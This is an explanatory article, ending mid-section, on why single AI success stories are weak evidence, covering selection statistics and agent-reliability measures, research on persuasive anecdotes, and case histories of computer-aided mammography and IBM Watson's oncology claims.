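# Single success stories and what later evidence showed about AI capabilities

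## What one success can and cannot show

Much of what people believe about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from single successes. A newspaper reports that a computer diagnosed a patient after doctors had failed, or a company shows its system passing a hard exam. A success anecdote is a report of one striking success, circulated without the denominator, which is the number of attempts or cases the success came from. A demonstration is a task that someone, usually the developer, has chosen and shown as evidence of what a system can do. Demonstrations tend to lack a denominator too.

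Stories of single successes have accompanied AI since hospitals began using software to read mammograms in the late 1990s, and researchers often did not measure a system's success rate until years after the stories spread. Some of the early claims failed, some held in part, and some were early signs of abilities that later tests confirmed. Readers can rarely tell which from the anecdote alone, for reasons that are partly arithmetic and partly psychological.

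A recent example is the cancer treatment of Rosie, a dog owned by Paul Conyngham, an Australian entrepreneur with 17 years' experience in machine learning. Vets found mast cell cancer in 2024, and surgery, chemotherapy and immunotherapy all failed. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), Conyngham spent about $3,000 on sequencing DNA from the tumour and from healthy blood, and asked ChatGPT to explain the biology. He modelled the mutated proteins with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, then persuaded scientists at two Australian universities to make a vaccine against the targets he had picked. After the first dose, in December 2025, the tumour on Rosie's leg shrank by 50 to 75%. News outlets around the world covered the story, but the disease progressed and vets put Rosie to sleep the following July, as the Turkish news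 site Haberler reported in *Yapay zeka desteğiyle Rosie için geliştirilen mRNA aşısı tümörü yüzde 75 küçülttü* (2026). By late August Conyngham had founded a company to make such vaccines for other dogs.

### Existence, rate and benefit

People hang three different claims on a story like this and slide between them without noticing.

An existence claim is a claim that a system has done something at least once. One case is enough to prove it, provided that the case happened as described and the system did the work. It is unclear whether Rosie's case meets the second condition, because an experienced engineer and two groups of university scientists did much of the work. "AI cured a tumour" is therefore a poor description even of the months when Rosie did well. Sometimes, though, a single success is all that matters. A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is just as useful if it is found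 on the thousandth attempt as on the first, as long as someone can check it.

A rate claim is a claim that a system succeeds in a specified share of a particular kind of case. It needs a denominator made up of cases selected before their outcomes are known. One dog's case can't provide a useful rate because nobody knows how many other owners tried something similar with a chatbot and had nothing to post about.

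Showing that a system is beneficial requires comparing outcomes with it to outcomes without it. Haberler credited the vaccine with lengthening Rosie's life, and it may have, but Rosie was a single animal and no one observed how long she would have lived untreated. How often a system is right can also differ from how much it helps. A system that is right 95% of the time is no help if it only gives doctors information they already have. One that is often wrong may still be worth having if its suggestions take little effort to check.

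In *AI Just Helped Create a Personalized Cancer Vaccine*, Bolt (2026) described a personalised mRNA therapy for people, meant to stop melanoma from returning. Its makers have taken it into a Phase 3 trial, the large comparative stage of drug testing. Such a trial can support a claim that the therapy benefits patients. Showing that AI improved the design would also require comparing designs made with and without it.

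### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose a diagnostic system is either poor, succeeding on 5% of cases, or good, succeeding on 80%. Someone picks one case at random, and the system succeeds on it. A good system is 16 times as likely as a poor one to produce that result, so a reader who began with even odds should now be about 94% confident that the system is good. One success on a case picked at random can therefore be strong evidence.

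Now suppose instead that someone ran 50 cases and reported only the best one. The relevant probability is now the chance of at least one success in 50 cases. This is 1 − 0.95^50, or 0.92, for the poor system and almost 1 for the good system. The ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds moves from 50% to 52%.

| Cases behind the story | Chance of a success to report, 5% system | Chance of a success to report, 80% system | Odds favouring the 80% system |
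|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.23 | over 0.99 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | over 0.99 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.64 | over 0.99 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 1.08 to 1 |

This can happen without anyone cheating. If fifty strangers each try the system once and only the one who succeeds posts about it, the numbers are the same. The calculation allows only two possible success rates and assumes that a report appears whenever there is a success. Changing these simplifying assumptions would change the figures, but the anecdote would still be weak evidence.

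A single success is much more informative when the number of attempts is disclosed. A system that succeeds 5% of the time produces exactly one success in 50 attempts about a fifth of the time, and an 80% system essentially never does. A report that "it worked once in 50 tries" is therefore overwhelming evidence for the 5% system over the 80% one. If the same person describes the same 50 tries only as "it worked", the report is almost no evidence for either.

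Even one honest attempt on a randomly chosen case is compatible with a wide range of success rates. The usual lower limit is the rate below which a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. With one success in one try, the probability of the result is the rate itself, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 5%. This is consistent with the 16 to 1 ratio, which compares two hypotheses, whereas the bound shows which rates the data cannot yet exclude. With n successes in a row, the bound rises to 0.05^(1/n), so ten in a row gives 74%, and it takes 29 to pass 90%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when every attempt succeeds, the common formula for the standard error gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty that the true rate is 100%.

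### Best of ten and all of ten

Language models usually produce different output on each run, so the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (best-of-k success) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (all-of-k success) is p^k.

If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.9 and makes k = 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success (best-of-k) is 0.9999999999, and the chance that all ten succeed (all-of-k) is 0.35. A developer who films ten takes of this system will practically always have a good one to show, but a customer who needs it to make ten payments in a row correctly will have at least one go wrong about two times in three.

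Researchers write the two measures as pass@k and pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents (language models that take actions through software tools), introduced pass^k and explained why both are useful. When a programmer can run automatic checks on each piece of generated code, one good answer among many is enough, because the checks will find it. Customer service has no such checks, so every conversation has to go right.

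An unbiased estimate of all-of-k success is the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain only successes. Raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu show. For a system that passed 18 of 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of all-of-10 success is 24%, while raising the pass rate to the tenth power gives 35%.

It also matters whether repeated attempts are independent. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the chance of succeeding on all ten attempts at a task is 35% for the first system and 90% for the second. Retrying a failed task is useless with the second system, but a user can learn which tasks to avoid. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally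 that when attempts with an average success rate of p share some hidden condition, the chance that all k succeed is at least p^k, and a large gap between the two is a reason to stop treating the runs as independent.

An average success rate cannot distinguish between those two systems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this criticism, among others, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They scored 15 models on consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence predicted its failures. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

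The gap between completing a task once and completing it every time can be very wide. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Grok model fully completed 20 of the tasks at least once, a Gemini model 19 and an Opus model 17. Opus completed 6 tasks on all eight attempts, Grok 1 and Gemini none. Opus therefore ranks last by single successes but first by consistency, which matters more when an agent has unsupervised access to a bank's accounts. Even so, 6 out of 25 is too low to justify giving it that access. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a high rate of succeeding at least once, combined with a low rate of succeeding every time, as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

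Training can also make a model succeed more often without noticeably expanding the set of tasks it can do at least once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 507 simulated business tasks with 20 runs each, where a run passes only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. Milletarì and Kundu used this test to compare a Qwen model before and after extra training. The training raised average single-attempt success by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the business area. When the model needed only one success in five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training probably made the model better at tasks it could already sometimes do. Checking only whether the model had ever done each task would have shown hardly any of the progress that a user would have noticed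 at once.

Running the same tasks more times removes only some of the uncertainty in a result. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as separate pieces of evidence gave a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure, which accounts for there being only 20 tasks, was 0.073. More runs also cannot correct for tasks that are unlike the ones users will bring.

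### Terms from medical testing

Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where a single success rate is not enough because a test can both miss disease and flag healthy people. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A story about a cancer that software caught is evidence only about sensitivity, and a program that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but no value. Specificity matters most when disease is rare. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 have cancer, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will find 9 of them but also flag 99 healthy people, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged has cancer.

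External validation means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. A model can score well on data from its training sites by relying on local quirks that don't help elsewhere, such as the look of images from one hospital's scanner. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospital does not reveal this problem, because their records contain the same quirks.

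A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use or not use a system and compares the results. Doctors cannot steer healthier patients or keener colleagues towards the new tool, so in a large enough trial the groups differ systematically only in whether they used it. This makes a randomised trial the most direct test of a benefit claim. It also shows what clinicians do with the system's output, which accuracy studies do not.

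### Why stories win, and when they don't

Single cases are weak evidence, but they can influence people more than better figures do, an effect psychologists have studied for decades. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an early experiment by Borgida and Nisbett in which recommendations from a handful of students swayed undergraduates' choice of courses, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not.

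Later results are more mixed, and the average difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics across all topics can be close to zero. However, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which pooled results from 61 papers, found that anecdotes were more persuasive when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or a decision affecting oneself. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was not about health or the outcome affected other people. Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, described people as "surprisingly irrational when choosing for self" (Booth, 2020, *UTA study*).

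The results also depend on what the experimenter measures. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that in health campaigns statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found something similar for environmental messages. Narratives raised both perceived risk and the intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as local framing.

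None of these studies was about AI, so applying them to it is an inference. A story about an AI saving a patient has nearly every feature that makes an anecdote more persuasive than statistics, while one about an AI writing a compiler has few. A published failure rate should therefore influence readers of the compiler story more.

*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 431 people read about vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Some read that the injections had worked for 87.3% of patients in a trial of 1,000, and others read only about Jamie, a patient in a trial, who got better. The two groups ended up with about equally favourable views. (Knowing that Jamie was in a trial may have led some readers to assume that other patients did well too.) A third group read the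 trial figure plus an account of Jamie *not* getting better. The account added no information, since the 12.7% of failures already included such patients, but this group's opinion of the treatment was much lower. The same effect appeared in a larger experiment with 1,539 people, even when a diagram showed Jamie as one figure among a hundred. So a story about an AI system's blunder can unfairly lower people's opinion of a system with a good success rate, just as a success story can unfairly raise their opinion of a new technology.

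People remember stories better than statistics, so stories affect their beliefs for longer. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked 985 people to guess whether a random review of a made-up product was positive, after showing them either a summary of several reviews or one review with its story. At first, the statistics moved beliefs by 20.6 percentage points and the stories by 18.3. A day later, these effects had fallen to 5.6 and 12.3 points. Participants correctly recalled the kind of information and its direction in 61% of cases for stories and 27% for statistics. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the effect of statistics faded by 73% in a day and that of stories by 32%. In a follow-up experiment in the 2022 paper, the statistic's effect lasted longer for people who imagined a typical review while reading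 it.

Corrections do not fully undo a story's effect on beliefs. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdicts on a fictional company, some with a vivid account attached, then told them that some of the verdicts concerned a different company. Those verdicts should have had no effect, but a bare verdict still shifted beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and a verdict with a story shifted them by 4.2. The effect is small, and it vanished when neutral accounts replaced the vivid ones. But participants heard the correction within minutes, in plain words and from the same source, whereas the studies that tested AI's best-known medical successes came out years after the headlines.

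## Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2015

Radiologists miss some breast cancers that are visible on the X-ray, and in the 1990s a Californian company, R2 Technology, built a computer-aided detection (CAD) system called ImageChecker to draw attention to them. The system scanned the film with a laser to make a digital image, searched the image for possible signs of cancer, and displayed the mammogram on a monitor with the suspicious spots marked. The FDA (1998), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, said in its approval announcement that the radiologist would first read the films in the usual way, then switch on the markers, look again at those spots on the original film and decide whether any needed follow-up.

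The FDA approved the system for use after the radiologist's initial reading was complete, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record, dated 26 June. A radiologist who looked at the system's markers first might search only the marked areas.

### The early evidence

Unlike Rosie's story, the early evidence for the software included detection rates from a large number of cases. The FDA relied on the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, and reported that the device raised the share of cancers radiologists detected from about 80% to almost 88%.

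The best-known study, *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000), was a retrospective analysis of 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities. In 427 of these cases, a radiologist had passed an earlier mammogram as clear. Panels of radiologists reread those earlier mammograms without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 should have led to a recall for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%.

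This shows that the software could mark cancers that people had missed, but not that a radiologist would have acted on the marks. All 115 films contained a cancer, whereas in ordinary screening about 5 women in 1,000 have one and nearly all marks are false alarms. The study also reported, as a favorable result, that 14 radiologists recalled no more women after their clinics installed the system (7.6%, against 8.3% before). That means they were dismissing almost every mark they saw, and nobody knows whether they would have dismissed the 89 correct ones too. The paper claimed only that the software "could have potentially helped".

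The manufacturer was less careful, and by March 2001 it was claiming that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could bring early detection of up to 20,500 more, according to *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. That is close to the proportion in the retrospective study, 89 of 427. For a later version of the software, the claim rose to 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a replacement claim, recorded in *P970058 S012* (2002), that the software could bring earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of screen-detected cancers, and only among women who'd had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

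In the other influential study, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey tested the software during actual screening of 12,860 women at one centre in Plano, Texas. One of two experienced breast radiologists recorded an unaided reading of each woman's mammogram, then immediately re-examined the spots the software had marked. *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, an Oncology News International article on Freer's conference talk in 2000, reported that the radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 8 more, all at an early stage, after seeing the marks. Freer and Ulissey's published abstract reports that the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5%, recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of women, and the share of biopsies that found cancer did not change.

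This is much better evidence than the retrospective study, because radiologists had to pick out the useful marks from the useless ones. But the second look could only add cancers to the total, so the study could not have shown a loss. According to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago also said at the talk that radiologists who knew the software was good at spotting tiny calcium deposits may have looked for them less carefully on the first reading. In that case, the same radiologists would have found some of the 8 extra cancers without the software.

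The study also found only 8 extra cancers. Allowing only for chance in that count, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Freer reported that the software made 2.8 marks per patient, which comes to about 36,000 marks in the whole study, or 4,500 for each extra cancer. The two specialists in the study may have checked these marks more patiently than a general radiologist would on a busy day. Freer said that other centres needed to repeat the work and hoped for a much larger study at many institutions.

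*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* gave an early warning about false alarms. In its test, 19 radiologists read 120 selected cases with and without the software. The cases included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that did not find them. With the software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases instead of 16.9%. About a quarter of the cases had cancer. If the same changes held in ordinary screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the software would add about 140 needless recalls for each additional cancer found.

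In 2004 the Radiological Society of North America issued a press release titled *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*. One of the main findings was that specialists using the software retrospectively "had the potential" to identify 71% of missed cancers. The headline left out that this finding was retrospective and concerned potential detections.

### Payment and adoption

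Approval alone did not lead to wide use of the software. In 2001, three years after approval, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. By 2008, they used it on 74% of screening mammograms for women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

Use of the software spread after Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, though accounts often date the higher payment to 2002. Congress passed a law at the end of 2000 that added $15 for each film mammogram converted to digital form and analysed by software. In *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), the Health Care Financing Administration told Medicare's contractors to start paying the extra fee on 1 April 2001. By March 2003 the fee was $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Use of the software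 rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, according to figures from Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, reported in Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*.

Medicare's payment for each reading mattered because the equipment was expensive. MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010) put the cost of installation at more than $100,000. At $15 a reading, a clinic would need about 6,700 paid readings to recover $100,000, which is feasible if it is busy.

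Still, the timing can't prove that payment alone drove adoption. The favourable studies appeared in 2000 and 2001, just before and just after the fee began, so radiologists who found them persuasive would have started using the software at about the same time. Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, quoted by Yee (2011) in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, gave several other reasons for using it: digital mammography machines came with the software built in, its marks were comforting to the reader, and they might help in defending a malpractice suit. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, found use somewhat higher in private offices than in hospitals, "although the differences are not great". A very large gap would have suggested that doctors used the software for the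 fees, but a small one doesn't rule that out, since hospitals collected fees too. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, reported that some radiologists doubted business concerns had much influence on the choice to use it.

Payment probably explains most of the speed of the rise. Besides setting a fee for the software, the same law raised the rate for digital mammograms, and clinics that bought digital machines got the software with them. Persuasion also played a part, since somebody had to convince Congress that the technology deserved a fee. Not all radiologists pushed for such payments. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*, the American College of Radiology opposed a manufacturer-backed bill to pay more for digital mammography, objecting that nobody had independently proved the technology better than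 existing methods.

### What happened in ordinary practice

Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of computer-aided mammography in everyday use in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. They linked 429,345 mammograms, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, to cancer registries. This let them count the cancers that screening missed, which Freer and Ulissey could not do by comparing two readings. Seven facilities had adopted the software, all using ImageChecker, and the researchers compared results at those seven before and after adoption.

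*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammography examinations read with computer-aided detection to 129,807 read without it. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read the examinations between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | Fenton (2007), before | Fenton (2007), after | Lehman (2015), without | Lehman (2015), with |
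|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Recalls per 100 screens | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |

In the 2007 study, the fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread, grew from 28% to 37% of the cancers detected. This fits Freer's remark that the software was better at spotting calcium deposits, a common sign of this form, than masses.

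Only 156 women screened with the software in that study had cancer, so its sensitivity estimates were imprecise. It also covered a period when radiologists were still getting used to the marks. Leaving out the first three months at each facility made no real difference, but three months is a short time to adjust. A 2011 follow-up by Fenton's group, which Yee reported, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted the software. It again found more false alarms and no gain in detection. A third study, in 2013, had slightly more favorable results. Among 163,099 women on Medicare, the software was associated with more diagnoses of in situ cancer and no change in invasive cancer overall, but the odds of a stage II to IV cancer were about 8% lower. Earlier detection would produce such a drop, though the effect was small and the study did not measure deaths.

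Lehman and colleagues had enough data to answer most doubts about sample size. After adjusting for differences between the women, they estimated that the odds of finding a cancer at a given screen were 0.99 times as high with the software as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.15. That range is compatible with a 10% gain in cancers found, but not with the 19.5% gain from Plano. Dropping each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

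Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. Because the same radiologists read both ways, the difference can't be explained by better or worse radiologists choosing to use the software. Sensitivity may have been lower with the software because radiologists took an unmarked image as reassurance. *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, in Patient Care, describes an earlier experiment on cancers that the software had failed to mark. Radiologists found 37.4% of these cancers when reading alone, but only 30.1% when they could see the software's output.

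This result needs more caution than the main one. The 107 radiologists read most of their mammograms with the software. They read only 45,990 without it, with perhaps 200 cancers among them. They may also have used the software for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues advised caution and concluded only that the software does not improve accuracy.

### Could the studies have missed a benefit?

In a commentary on the Lehman study, Fenton suggested that the switch from film to digital may have made the software's benefit too small to detect, since digital images are easier to read in some respects. This is possible, but it is a poor defence of the fee, because insurers would still have been paying for redundant software. The 2007 study, which covered the years when film was standard, also found no clear gain in detection.

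Sensitivity can also barely rise even when the software helps, because these studies count a cancer only if screening finds it or it comes to light within about a year. Suppose that radiologists find 80 of 100 such cancers, and the software then reveals 8 more that would otherwise have stayed hidden for two years. Sensitivity rises only from 80% (80 of 100) to 81% (88 of 108), even though 8 women are diagnosed earlier. But the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens would then rise by 10%, and in Lehman's data it didn't rise.

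A third possibility is that the software worked but doctors used it badly. Fenton told Yee that doctors in daily practice may not follow the procedure as strictly as doctors in a study. If so, the existence claim is still true, because the software did mark missed cancers, but the benefit claim is false, because patients get the care given in daily practice.

The best evidence in favour of the software came from Britain, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial published in 2008, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two, which would help a health service short of radiologists. However, the trial did not compare one reader using the software with one reader working alone, which was the choice most American clinics faced. Neither Fenton nor Lehman assigned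 women at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

### What Medicare did next

Lehman estimated that by 2015 the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. By then it was used on over 90% of mammograms, according to the passage of Fenton's commentary in Cancer.fr's *Is it time to stop paying for computer-aided mammography?*. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton (2015) asked Congress to withdraw coverage.

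Medicare ended the separate fee in January 2017 but still covered the software. It included the software in the payment for the mammogram, and the total for a screening examination was lower than the two payments combined in 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), an American Medical Association guide to the billing codes, said that the new codes combined the two services because the software was "now typically performed with mammography" and the combination reflected "the current standard of care". This official reason was unrelated to the studies. From 2018, according to Nevada Medicaid's *Web Announcement 1627* (2018), the screening code covered computer-aided detection "when performed", so a clinic received the same payment whether or not it used the software.

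## How Watson's success stories reached hospitals, 2011 to 2017

In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering computer system, beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson was famous before it had any medical use, unlike ImageChecker, which few people outside radiology had heard of. IBM spent the next six years trying to turn that fame into a business, most visibly in cancer care.

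Watson's quiz-show win was good evidence that it could answer quiz questions. According to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*, David Ferrucci, who led Watson's development, listed five things IBM wanted to measure: coverage of many subjects, understanding of complicated language, precision, well-judged confidence and speed. Viewers saw the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so they could judge how often Watson was right. The win was weaker evidence about medicine. A quiz question has one right answer, written down beforehand, but specialists often disagree about the best treatment for a cancer patient, and nobody finds out how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

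Some people saw the problem at once. The NESS (2011), a sceptics' blog, quoted a writer who hoped Watson's win over Jennings and Rutter might help convince the public that a computer could beat House, the brilliant diagnostician in a television drama. The blog called this a misguided reading of what Watson had done.

IBM and its partners kept linking Watson's quiz win to health care anyway. In 2012 IBM and WellPoint, then the second-largest American health insurer, discussed their plans at an event on Capitol Hill. *What Is The Future Of Health Care?*, KFF Health News' report on the event, opened with the quiz win, then added that "the actual how-to part is still being worked out".

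Watson's first commercial products came in February 2013. One was a lung cancer adviser, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the other helped insurers decide which treatments to approve. Fitzgerald (2013), in *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*, wrote that Watson was "graduating from its medical residency" and that both products used the skills it had shown on television. IBM also announced that Watson's performance had improved by 240% since the quiz, which probably referred to computing speed rather than medical skill. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's launch announcement, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, the first two cancer practices to adopt the adviser would begin by testing it and suggesting ways to make it easier to use.

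### Where the 90% figure came from

Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson's open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*, summarising a Forbes article, reported a claim by Samuel Nussbaum, chief medical officer of WellPoint, which was then the only reseller of Watson's lung cancer adviser. Nussbaum said that doctors made accurate treatment decisions in lung cancer 50% of the time and that Watson could do so 90% of the time. The summary mentions no study behind either number. His claim became the most repeated statistic about Watson in medicine, but with treatment decisions changed to diagnosis, so that Watson was said to diagnose lung cancer correctly 90% of the time and doctors only 50%.

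The 50% figure for doctors may have started as a statistic about American medicine in general. At an IBM conference that June, Nussbaum told the audience that studies showed patients got the right treatment only 55% of the time, and compared seeing a doctor to flipping a coin. Someone may have rounded that number down and applied it to lung cancer, but this is a guess.

The 90% success rate announced for Watson at the February launch is harder to explain. SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013), which reported the June speech, noted that the system had been live for no more than three months and that doctors had used it in only a few cases, so the rate can't have come from that use. It could have come from test cases, but someone would have had to decide which answers were right, and the obvious people to do that were the Memorial Sloan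 Kettering doctors who were training the system. In that case, the 90% would measure how often Watson matched those doctors' choices. Comparing it to a figure for the care that ordinary patients receive would be meaningless, since patients can miss out on the right treatment for many reasons besides a doctor's bad decision.

Nussbaum also said that in at least one case, Watson had proposed a plan with better odds than the one a leading oncologist first recommended, and that the recommendation changed. The article does not report how the patient did.

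Some news reports described Watson as a tool for diagnosing cancer, when its role was to help assess treatments. Fitzgerald's launch story described the new product as one "to help diagnose and treat lung cancer". Three days later, Insurance Journal's *Insurers Begin Employing IBM's Supercomputer Watson* (2013) ran nearly the same text, but correctly described a product "to help assess treatments for lung cancer". The error was still appearing in June 2017, when Slashdot's *IBM Says Watson Health's AI Is Getting Really Good at Diagnosing Cancer* contradicted its own headline by quoting Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at IBM, who had told a reporter that Watson was "not making a diagnosis".

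### The patient in Tokyo

The most famous Watson case did involve a diagnosis. In January 2015 a woman in her sixties entered the hospital of the University of Tokyo's Institute of Medical Science, where doctors diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. The Japan Times reported that she had chemotherapy, "which successfully attacked the cancer cells". According to Asian Scientist's *IBM's Watson Detected Rare Leukemia In Just 10 Minutes* (2016), she recovered unusually slowly from the follow-up treatment, and her doctors began to suspect a different type of leukaemia.

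The doctors compared the patient's genetic data with Watson's database. The data contained more than a thousand mutations, most of them irrelevant to her illness, and Watson identified the relevant ones in ten minutes. The doctors concluded that she had a secondary leukaemia that had developed from myelodysplastic syndromes, disorders in which the marrow cannot produce enough normal blood cells.

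Arinobu Tojo, who led the team, said the doctors would have reached the same conclusion by going through the data by hand. That would have taken about two weeks, he said, and speed matters in leukaemia because the disease moves fast. "It might be an exaggeration to say AI saved her life," he added. He also said that Watson still made mistakes.

In a later, more detailed report by the institute's doctors, *AI 等の ICT を用いた診療支援に関する研究*, the haematologist 横山 (2018) described a 65-year-old woman who is almost certainly the same patient, though the report does not link her to the news stories. She had acute myeloid leukaemia, and her marrow was not making enough blood cells, which made it hard to continue ordinary chemotherapy. The team sequenced the protein-coding parts of her genome, and a supercomputer found 1,477 mutations. Watson took ten minutes to pick out one in the STAG2 gene, a mutation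 characteristic of leukaemias that develop from myelodysplastic syndromes.

The doctors made the diagnosis by weighing the STAG2 result together with published research and the patient's tissue samples and medical history. The only drug Watson proposed was unavailable in Japan, even through a clinical trial. The doctors instead chose azacitidine, a treatment for myelodysplastic syndromes, partly because she had a mutation in another gene, TET2, that earlier studies had linked to a good response. Her marrow recovered and she no longer needed transfusions.

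The claim that Watson picked out a mutation pointing to the right diagnosis holds up. Whether this made a difference to the patient is less clear. If Tojo was right that the doctors would have reached the diagnosis anyway, Watson saved about two weeks, and no one can know what two weeks would have meant for her. Watson may have contributed more, because the 2018 report states that only Watson put forward the STAG2 mutation, which seems to mean that the doctors' own search missed it. That is hard to reconcile with Tojo's remark, and it is the best evidence in the case that Watson gave the doctors something they didn't already have.

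The same report describes another patient who did not become famous, a 55-year-old man with a lymphoma that kept returning in his central nervous system. Watson took a few minutes to find the mutation driving the cancer and suggest ibrutinib, a drug that had worked in similar patients. A specialist took three days to reach the same answer. But Japan had not approved ibrutinib for his type of lymphoma, so his treatment stayed the same. Watson's output was better here than in the woman's case, because it named a suitable drug, but it did not lead to a recovery that the press could report.

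### How the story changed

News outlets around the world reported the woman's story in August 2016, and most made it more dramatic. SiliconANGLE's *Watson correctly diagnoses woman after doctors were stumped* (2016) reported that the first treatment "proved ineffective" and that Watson proposed the one that worked. Engadget's *IBM's Watson AI saved a woman from leukemia* (2016) called the case Watson's greatest feat so far. HuffPost UK's *IBM's Watson AI Saves Woman's Life By Diagnosing Rare Form of Leukaemia* described a task that had "baffled doctors at the University of Tokyo for months". Watson did not arrive at the institute until 1 July 2015, so the doctors could not have used it for much of that time.

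Popular Science also credited Watson with recommending the successful treatment, which the doctors' report contradicts. NDTV, using a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, wrote that the disease had "gone undetected using conventional methods". Healthcare Innovation, a magazine for people who buy hospital software, repeated this claim.

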